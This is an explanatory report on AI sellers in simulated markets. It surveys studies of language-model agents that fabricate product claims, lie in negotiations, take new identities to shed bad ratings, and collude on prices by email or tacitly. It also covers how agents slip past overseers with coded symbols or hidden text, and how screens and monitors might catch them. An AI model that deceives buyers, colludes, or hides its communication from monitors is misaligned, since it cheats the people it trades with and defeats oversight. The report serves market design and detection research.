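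The team ran the market five times with ratings alone and five times with ratings and warrants. Each run had ten sellers and ten buyers and lasted ten rounds. Warrants cut the average number of counterfeit sales per run from 45.8 to 14.0. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. Both sides gained because sellers made many more good products. The number of counterfeits varied a lot between runs, but the drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

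It is less clear that the stake caused this. The sellers' total of $1,625 is exactly what they would have made if all 14 counterfeits had earned the full $6, so it reflects no forfeited stakes. Sellers may not have warranted their counterfeits, buyers may not have challenged them, or the totals may exclude penalties.

Buyers in these markets also bought everything on sale, with or without a warranty. A seller could have kept listing unwarranted counterfeits at no risk, so the most profitable strategy was the same in both markets. The sellers still became more honest, perhaps because their instructions now described in detail what they could lose by cheating. They were also already fairly honest under ratings alone. Sellers acting only for profit could have listed 900 counterfeits per run, but these sellers sold about 46.

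What the GPT-4o sellers said they would do gives a reason to doubt that the model is mostly honest. In markets with ratings alone, the researchers interviewed every seller each round and kept the answers out of its memory. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, sellers always said they would deliver poor products. They said they would take a new identity to shed bad reviews in 63% of answers and exploit buyers' ignorance at the start in 43%. They less often said they would cut prices to get a good rating quickly (23%) or cheat during the delay before ratings appear (16%).

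These answers are weak evidence of real plans. Each question offered only two choices, and the one about new identities stated that the seller had collected bad reviews through fraud, whether or not this was true. However, sellers did restart with a clean record about 11 times per run. They also listed about 132 counterfeits per run, nearly three times as many as in the ratings-only markets that the team used as the baseline for judging warrants. That baseline is uncertain because each type of market was run only five times.

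Lei and colleagues then pressured sellers by posting a notice in a channel where sellers could message one another. Depending on the market, the notice reported higher platform fees, a large debt payment or rivals' price cuts.

| Notice | Counterfeits with ratings alone | Counterfeits with ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Debt payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Rivals cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

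The paper concludes that warrants work less well when competition squeezes profit margins. But the platform still fixed every price, so the notice about price cuts changed what sellers read without changing their margins. Counterfeits were also rarer in all of these markets than the 45.8 in the original ones, although the notices were supposed to make honesty harder. The message channel may have had its own effect, which the experiment can't separate from that of the notices.

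Some evidence comes from work with human buyers. In an experiment with 250 people, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) found that staked claims limited deception by AI sellers (*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*). *Truth Warrants* may describe the same experiment, since it shares several researchers with that paper and reports the same number of people and a similar number of sales rounds.

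### Asking merchants to be honest

Warrants need someone who can establish the truth after a sale. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a platform that receives only complaints and never learns the truth. The merchants were four language models, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since surpassed by newer models. Each wrote listings for products from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands. The simulator published only some of a product's true features, and the merchant could add claims to the listing. The fabrication rate is the share of these added claims that the product's full record doesn't support.

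The team first tried six ways of asking for honesty, including a polite request, a strict ban, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. Under an instruction to beat rivals at all costs, the fabrication rate was still 43% to 93%, compared with 82% to 99% with no request. Under an instruction to match whatever rivals claimed, it was 52% to 83%, compared with 65% to 88%. The only wording with a large effect was a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty. Under the instruction to beat rivals, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but only to 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

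The competing instructions contradicted the honesty requests. One told merchants that beating rivals on attractiveness was their "ONLY objective", and the other told them to "Ignore generic disclaimers". The experiment therefore shows that such an order from the owner overrides an honesty instruction, but not that agents lie whenever they face competition. In the second-hand markets described earlier, newer models under ordinary instructions rarely overstated an item's condition.

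Merchants could also win sales by lying. Yang and colleagues had the same four models act as buyers and choose between an honest listing and a copy with invented features. With one invented feature, Gemma chose the copy 80% of the time, and it did so more often as the researchers added more. The other three models chose the copy at least 95% of the time. The buyers had no ratings to consult and no way to check the features, so a careful person might have made the same choice, but an honest merchant still loses those sales.

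### A penalty built from complaints

Yang and colleagues' penalty, which they call CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation after each round by

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *r* is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as a rating of up to five stars. *D* is the share of its customers who complain, and *c* sets the overall severity.

The term *D* − *τ* protects honest merchants. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, at a rate of 5% in the main simulation. The platform ignores complaints up to a threshold *τ* of 7.5% and penalises only the excess. It sets the threshold by looking at the merchants with the fewest complaints and assuming that most of them are honest. That assumption fails if cheats take over the market, and on ERC-8004's registries they could do so for a fraction of a cent per identity.

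The factor 1 + *λr* makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good ratings, because customers scrutinise a trusted merchant less and each lie draws fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues set *λ* at about 3.6, so the penalty per excess complaint is 4.6 times as large for a five-star merchant as for one with no stars. If *c* is 1 and 17.5% of customers complain, a four-star merchant loses about 1.9 stars and a two-star merchant about 1.2. They based *λ* on an assumption about how scrutiny declines, which a real platform would have to measure.

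In the simulation, honest merchants kept all of their sales under CARP, but lost 4% under the Beta reputation score and 11% under CARP with the threshold removed. CARP also protected buyers from merchants that kept lying, because the simulator sent fewer customers to sellers with low ratings.

### The penalty alone changed almost nothing

To test whether the penalty also made merchants more honest, Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the same market over six rounds. The first had no penalty for lying and no extra messages. The second also had no penalty, but merchants sometimes received a neutral note asking them to review their approach. The third combined the penalty with the neutral note, and the fourth combined it with a note called SPARC, which a merchant received after its rating fell. The SPARC note said that a change in the merchant's last listing was hurting its reputation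 and sales, and told it to reverse the change.

The neutral note had hardly any effect, with or without the penalty. Merchants kept inventing features even as their ratings and sales fell. SPARC reduced this fabrication. In a version that kept repeating the lesson after the rating recovered, fabrication was 57 percentage points lower for Gemma and 62 points lower for Llama, the two open models, than with the neutral note and no penalty. It was 17 points lower for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 points lower for Gemini. Without the repetition, merchants were honest while their ratings were falling but went back to inventing features once the ratings had recovered.

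Knowing the rule in advance did not stop merchants from fabricating claims. In a separate comparison, merchants read every round that false claims lead to complaints, lower ratings and lost sales. Under the penalty, they mentioned correcting their own mistakes in 27% to 69% of their stated reasons, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With SPARC, fabrication fell to between 6% and 31%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the merchants' new honesty to self-interest rather than obedience, because SPARC never mentions honesty. But SPARC includes an instruction to reverse the last change, and the merchants may simply have obeyed it. Giving merchants SPARC without penalizing lies would separate the two explanations, but none of the four versions does this. If merchants still removed their false claims in that case, the penalty would matter only as a trigger for the message.

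Whoever runs the merchant's agent can also leave out the SPARC message. A platform could send it as an ordinary notification, which might help an honest merchant whose agent had started to exaggerate, but a fraudulent merchant would tell the agent to ignore it.

The scheme works only if cheated customers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones, and no message can fix this limit. A perfectly calculating merchant can lie just enough to keep complaints at the threshold. In the main simulation this misleads only 2.3% of buyers, but the share rises to 12.5% when satisfied customers complain four times as often. A language model told to do this lied far too much and lost its rating. The penalty stops restraining anyone as the complaint rate of cheated customers approaches the threshold.

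If the translation seller always skips the second review and only 2% of retailers notice and complain, it gets fewer complaints than an honest seller with a false-complaint rate of 5%, so it pays no penalty for skipping the review.

### Buyers who don't punish, sellers who don't connect

A penalty can fail because nobody imposes it. GPT-5.1 buyers returned to cheap sellers that had under-treated them, and GPT-4o buyers bought everything on offer, so ratings did those sellers little harm. In Yang and colleagues' market, the simulator automatically cut a bad merchant's sales, but the penalty still failed because merchants didn't connect the lost sales with their own lies. A platform that relies on reputation has to solve both problems. The first looks easier to solve, because a few lines of ordinary code can refuse any seller below a given score.

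The results conflict over whether stating a rule is enough to make agents more honest. Describing the warrant rules seems to have made GPT-4o sellers more honest, but fabrication stayed high among Yang and colleagues' merchants when they were told about the reputation penalty. The difference may come from the models. It may also come from the incentive to lie, because Yang and colleagues told their merchants that omitting an attractive claim would lose buyers, while the GPT-4o sellers could sell every honest product they made.

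These results don't refute the view that incentives work, because that view is mainly about owners. All three simulations kept the sellers' instructions fixed and lasted at most 16 rounds, so no owner had a chance to respond. If a retailer deals with a firm whose agent keeps forfeiting $60 stakes, the firm can rewrite the agent's instructions, replace the model or add a program that calculates whether a lie would be profitable. It can also train the model on its profits. Such training made agents less honest in the grocery-bargaining experiments, where lying carried no penalty. The same training might teach an agent to tell the truth if the stake were large enough, but if the stake were too small, it would teach the agent to cheat more reliably than an untrained model does.

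### Newer models and real money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has run more recent models in simulated vending businesses, and its results suggest that honesty can change from one release to the next while the rules stay the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception the company had found in several earlier Claude models, though its business also performed worse. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that the deception had returned. In one negotiation, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. The Massachusetts court in *Kabatchnick* let a tenant sue over this kind of lie.

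Newer models also break promises to one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals in Andon Labs' August test and soon sold below it. A platform that sets its stakes based on how one model behaves might therefore have to set them again when sellers upgrade their models.

These tests compared models rather than penalties. Anthropic's employee market involved real goods (more than 500 items, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*), but it also varied the models and kept the rules the same. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which current agents stood to lose different amounts of real money for lying. Such a trial would be fairly cheap if each job were the size of the translation order. Researchers could give firms real $200 jobs,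 set stakes above and below the $60 threshold, and let owners change their agents' instructions after each loss. If cheating fell sharply once the stake passed $60, that would be good evidence that at least the owners were calculating whether cheating was profitable.

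## Whether colluding agents can be caught

A stake deters the translation seller only if the judge who can take it away isn't secretly working for the seller. The other safeguards also depend on some parties being independent. Ratings and certificates are useful only if the customers and associations that issue them are separate from the seller. Escrow needs an evaluator that neither side controls. A sceptical buyer's agent learns little from comparing three quotes if the sellers wrote them together. A marketplace that refunds cheated buyers loses money when a buyer and a seller stage a fraud.

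In price-fixing, sellers who should compete keep their prices high, as when three translation agents all insist on $200. A bidding ring does the same in an auction. In the earlier second-price auction, sellers with costs of $150, $165 and $190 bid honestly, and the $150 seller won and received $165. If the other two agree to bid $250, the retailer's limit, the $150 seller receives $250 and can share the extra $85 with them.

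A kickback needs only one seller and the buyer's own agent. Suppose the agent buys from a seller charging $200 instead of an equally good one charging $180 because the first pays the agent's developer $15 per order. The manager's mandate allows payments of up to $250, so the payment checks wouldn't stop the purchase.

### How two sellers can hold a price of $200

Suppose two translation agencies compete every week for ten identical orders, each costing $150 to fill. Buyers choose the lower price, and the agencies split the orders if their prices are equal. With prices in whole dollars, competition pushes the price down to $151, and each agency earns $5 a week. If both charge $200, each earns $250. But either could charge $199 instead, win all ten orders and earn $490 that week.

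What holds the price at $200 is the fear of what happens next. Suppose each agency responds to a cut by charging $151 from then on, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. If *d* is again the weight a seller gives to the next week relative to this one, keeping the price at $200 is at least as profitable as cutting it when

250/(1 − *d*) ≥ 490 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ 0.495.

If five agencies share the ten orders, *d* has to be at least 0.8, because each agency has less to lose from a price war and more to gain from cutting its price.

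The agencies might agree on $200 by exchanging messages, which is explicit collusion. They might also reach it through tacit coordination, where one raises its price and the other follows because each has worked out that the other would match a price cut. Buyers overpay by $49 per order either way, but only explicit collusion leaves messages for an investigator to find.

### Pricing experiments without messages

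The first programs shown to collude were much simpler than language models. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price brings in each situation. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds. Sceptics doubted that firms would use programs that took so long to train and were easy for rivals to exploit.

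Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers over 300 rounds. Each product cost $1 to make. Sellers competing in a single round would charge $1.47, while a monopolist owning both would charge $1.92. The agents saw each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and they were instructed to seek long-run profit without any suggestion to collude.

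The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated the importance of profit. When the instructions instead mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the price averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The team reran the profit-focused instructions with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

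The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Retaliation was much milder than a grim trigger, in which one price cut ends cooperation permanently. Under the more profitable instructions, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round.

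In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion between AI sellers survives when the sellers differ. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead they instructed each agent to look.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
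| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The competitive price usually falls when a seller joins, so the same high price is further above it, which can explain the odd-looking figure for three sellers. The effect of patience fits the theory. By contrast, Fish and colleagues found almost no change when they told GPT-4 that earlier profit was better than later profit, perhaps because their instructions still asked for profit "over many periods".

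Profits also differ by model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) scored nine models on a scale where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98%, GPT-5 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. With three, they scored 36%, 27% and 19%, though the three-seller scores varied widely and come from only six runs per model. Five of the six open models, all small and old, priced so low that they earned less than competitive profits.

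The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they chose one price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices. Agents that received a summary and set a range of prices with probabilities every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An auditor who looked only at the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

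Sellers can also collude by dividing up the market. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to sell and the market sets the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model firms selling two products divided them between themselves without being told to. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, so some specialisation would be normal. But with the reported demand figures, the firm with the higher production cost should still have made about 36% of a product's sales under competition. If it leaves that market to its rival, the price rises from about $63 to $70.

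### When sellers can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market in which five buyers and five sellers posted offers for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions with GPT-4.1 as the sellers, an overseer read the sellers' messages and could restrict them to five characters. In other GPT-4.1 sessions, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission agents that didn't keep their margins healthy.

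| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 |

When sellers could message each other, their asking prices moved closer together and rose above $90, but the effect on trade prices was small and uncertain. These sellers also earned less in total, probably because they asked too much and lost trades. The overseer lowered prices only when nobody was pressing the sellers for profit. The jump to $96 may not be collusion, since each seller had its own reason to hold out for a high price once its survival depended on its margins. In a separate comparison of two models that are now old, prices averaged $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers.

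*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined newer models in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending simulation. Agents running on 13 models exchanged 2,583 emails over 20 simulated years. Their instructions told them to run a profitable business and didn't mention collusion or deception. A classifier flagged 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive, and roughly 70 of those (about a fifth) involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and said two other sellers were already discussing it.

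Such proposals made up an especially large share of the flagged emails from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. But a proposal doesn't show that prices rose, because agents may break their word, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Andon Labs' August test.

There is little evidence on still newer models. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried a two-seller pricing market with GPT-6-Luna but couldn't use it to test whether collusion persists, because fresh agents had no habit of competitive pricing to return to.

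### Looking for collusion, step by step

An investigator would usually start with prices and bids, which are the easiest data to get. Warning signs include prices that hardly move when costs change, bidders who take turns winning, and losing bids unrelated to the bidder's costs. Robert Porter and Douglas Zona found the last pattern in 1993 among members of a ring bidding for highway contracts on Long Island. Another study examined a ring that sold frozen fish to the US military. When the ring collapsed, prices fell by 16%, and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, rose by more than 200%.

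The next step is to compare profits with a competitive benchmark. Experimenters can make this comparison exactly, since they set the market's costs and demand themselves, but an investigator has to estimate both. A price of $200 for a translation looks suspicious if the work costs $150 and normal if it costs $190. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), the tools an authority can use depend on the information it has, which may be only part of the price history.

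*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test that needs a seller's own pricing data but not its source code. A seller fails if it could have earned much more by consistently replacing one price with another. Each agency in the example would fail because it gives up $240 a week by charging $200 instead of $199. The test works only if the seller has occasionally tried every price, and the data required grow with the square of the number of possible prices. Careful colluders might still pass. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) proves that sellers can coordinate while each one's prices look competitive when viewed separately.

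If the agents exchanged messages, an investigator can have a language model read them. Li and colleagues repeated their classification with models from two other companies. Each model's classifications matched the first model's on at least 93% of all emails, but on the flagged emails, agreement between any two models was only 73% to 75%. A reader can also miss signals. After Agrawal's overseer cut messages to five characters, some sellers sent single symbols that apparently meant "hold" or "lower". Language models can also hide information in text that looks ordinary, so a clean message log doesn't prove that agents acted independently.

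Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can also help catch collusion. Lee and Park conclude that it can't be the only safeguard, but they measured how well the reasoning matched behaviour, not how many colluders a monitor would catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, wrote openly about cooperating, so a monitor could have flagged it. GPT-5's reasoning accurately described which prices it was responding to, yet it still charged more than the competitive price. A monitor that looks only for dishonest reasoning would miss an agent that honestly explains why it won't undercut its rival.

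Finally, an investigator can check whether supposed competitors share an owner or a source of money, as researchers did with reviewers' wallets. For kickbacks, the investigator would look for payments from the seller to the agent's developer. The retailer can also test its agent by showing it the same offers with the sellers' names swapped. If the agent still prefers one name at a higher price, it is wrongly favouring that seller. The test has to present the offers in random order, so that a bias towards the first offer isn't mistaken for a kickback.

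### Why honest sellers trigger alarms

Like fraud monitors, screens for collusion produce mostly false alarms when what they look for is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 markets contain a colluding ring, and a screen flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest markets. It flags 90 rings and 495 honest markets, so only 15% of the alarms are real. If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 77% of the markets flagged by both would contain rings. But the tests' mistakes are often related. For example, a rise in translators' wages could make honest sellers of translations look suspicious in both.

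Shared models make colluding agents harder to catch. If two agencies with the same costs give similar instructions to the same model, it may quote $187 for both, even if neither agency knows the other exists. Programs can also end up with high prices without monitoring each other. Bichler and colleagues ran markets between copies of UCB, a simple program that learned only from its own profits. Prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. A screen for high prices would correctly show that buyers were paying too much, but it would be wrong to infer an agreement from that result.

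Investigators can rerun a program, which they can't do with a person. Fish and colleagues did this by resetting their agents to earlier rounds and changing the agents' notes. An investigator could feed an agency's agent a false report that its rival had cut its price to $180. If the agent's quote doesn't change, matching prices probably come from the shared model. If the agent responds with a temporary price war, it is reacting to its rival, but that doesn't prove an agreement. The agency would have to hand over the program it actually uses, and attested hardware could help confirm that it had.

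### What counts as illegal

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law even if they never carry out the plan. Tacit coordination, in which firms follow each other's prices but each decides independently, is not illegal in itself. A plaintiff who shows parallel prices therefore needs further evidence of an agreement, such as messages or behaviour that would make no sense without one. An invitation to fix prices that a rival refuses isn't an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission has treated such invitations as unfair competition.

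EU law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms don't reach a full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Firms may still adapt to what their rivals do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU's highest court held that parallel prices prove collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court allowed judges to presume that agencies that knew of the message and didn't object had taken part in a concerted practice.

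The two translation agencies would therefore probably break no law in either place if they reached $200 only by watching each other's prices. If their agents had agreed on that price by email, the firms would face much more legal risk, although courts have hardly considered agreements made entirely by programs. Using software to carry out a human agreement is no defence. In 2015, US prosecutors charged an online poster seller who had agreed on prices with rivals and used algorithms to apply them. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

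### Making collusion harder

Because the law mostly doesn't prohibit tacit coordination, preventing it depends more on market rules. One option is to hide sellers' prices from their rivals. If an agency can undercut the other for four weeks before the other is sure of it, the required *d* rises from 0.495 to 0.84. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rental-pricing software, similarly targeted data sharing among landlords. But prices are difficult to hide in an open market, because a seller can pose as a buyer and ask a rival for a quote.

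A platform can also choose at random which sellers may quote. If three of 12 agencies form a ring and the platform invites three, the chance that it invites only ring members is one in 220. But if the ring registers 27 more names, that chance rises to 44%, so random selection depends on identity checks.

Replacing one colluding agent may not stop the collusion. The agents in Cahyono's main experiment checked each other's work and had learned to approve it without the evidence the rules required. When Cahyono replaced one of the two GPT-6-Luna agents and kept rewarding approvals, the new pair started doing the same within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with two of 15 runs for two fresh agents. These agents weren't fixing prices, but an escrow evaluator that keeps meeting the same seller could develop a similar habit.

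The second-price auction rewards honest bids, but it also protects rings. If the seller with a cost of $150 bids $150 and the others bid $250 as agreed, the seller with a cost of $165 can't profit by breaking the agreement, because it would have to bid below $150 to win. If the auction instead pays winners their own bid, the ring's chosen winner has to bid close to $250 to collect the extra profit, and the seller with a cost of $165 could then bid $249, win and earn $84. The economist Marc Robinson made this argument in 1985. However, when winners are paid their own bid, honest sellers no longer do best by bidding their costs.

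Pay-your-bid auctions are also vulnerable to collusion. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally, which in theory should leave them with almost no profit. Each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions noted that lower bids meant lower payments, compared with 0.6% when the instructions noted that higher bids win more often. The buyer in an auction for translations can limit such losses by setting a maximum price, at the risk of getting no bids.

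Adding an independent competitor may be simpler. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), two language-model firms reached prices above the competitive level, but a language-model firm facing a rival that always behaved competitively gradually began to behave competitively too. A platform could run or subsidise such a seller. Telling agents not to collude is less dependable. In Cahyono's summary of earlier work on Cournot markets, a rule given only in the agents' instructions was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked.

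Rewards for informers can help expose explicit agreements. US and EU authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess, and since 2025 the US Justice Department has offered individual informers up to 30% of large criminal fines. A platform could copy these programs by taking deposits from sellers and paying a colluder's deposit to the first partner to prove the agreement. Each translation agency gains $245 a week from colluding, which is worth $2,450 if *d* is 0.9, so the reward must be at least that large. Signed messages would make the proof hard to forge. Rewards don't help when an agency has only followed its rival's prices, because there is no agreement to report.

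### What would show that detection works

Investigators could first test their screens on old cases where a court established who colluded and when, mixed with similar markets where nobody has found a cartel. This would measure how often the screens are right about collusion between people, but agents may leave different traces. Keppo and colleagues cite a more relevant finding from German petrol stations, where margins rose with algorithmic pricing only if all the local competitors had adopted it. This suggests weaker competition, but it doesn't show whether any two stations had an agreement.

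A marketplace could learn more by hiding rivals' prices in a random half of its product categories and seeing whether prices fall there. With a regulator's permission, researchers could also run real sellers, instruct some to collude, let others use the same model independently, and compensate the buyers. Investigators who didn't know which sellers had been told to collude would then try to find the rings. If one market in 100 contains a ring and a screening method catches 90% of rings, it must flag fewer than 1% of honest markets for most of the markets it flags to contain one.
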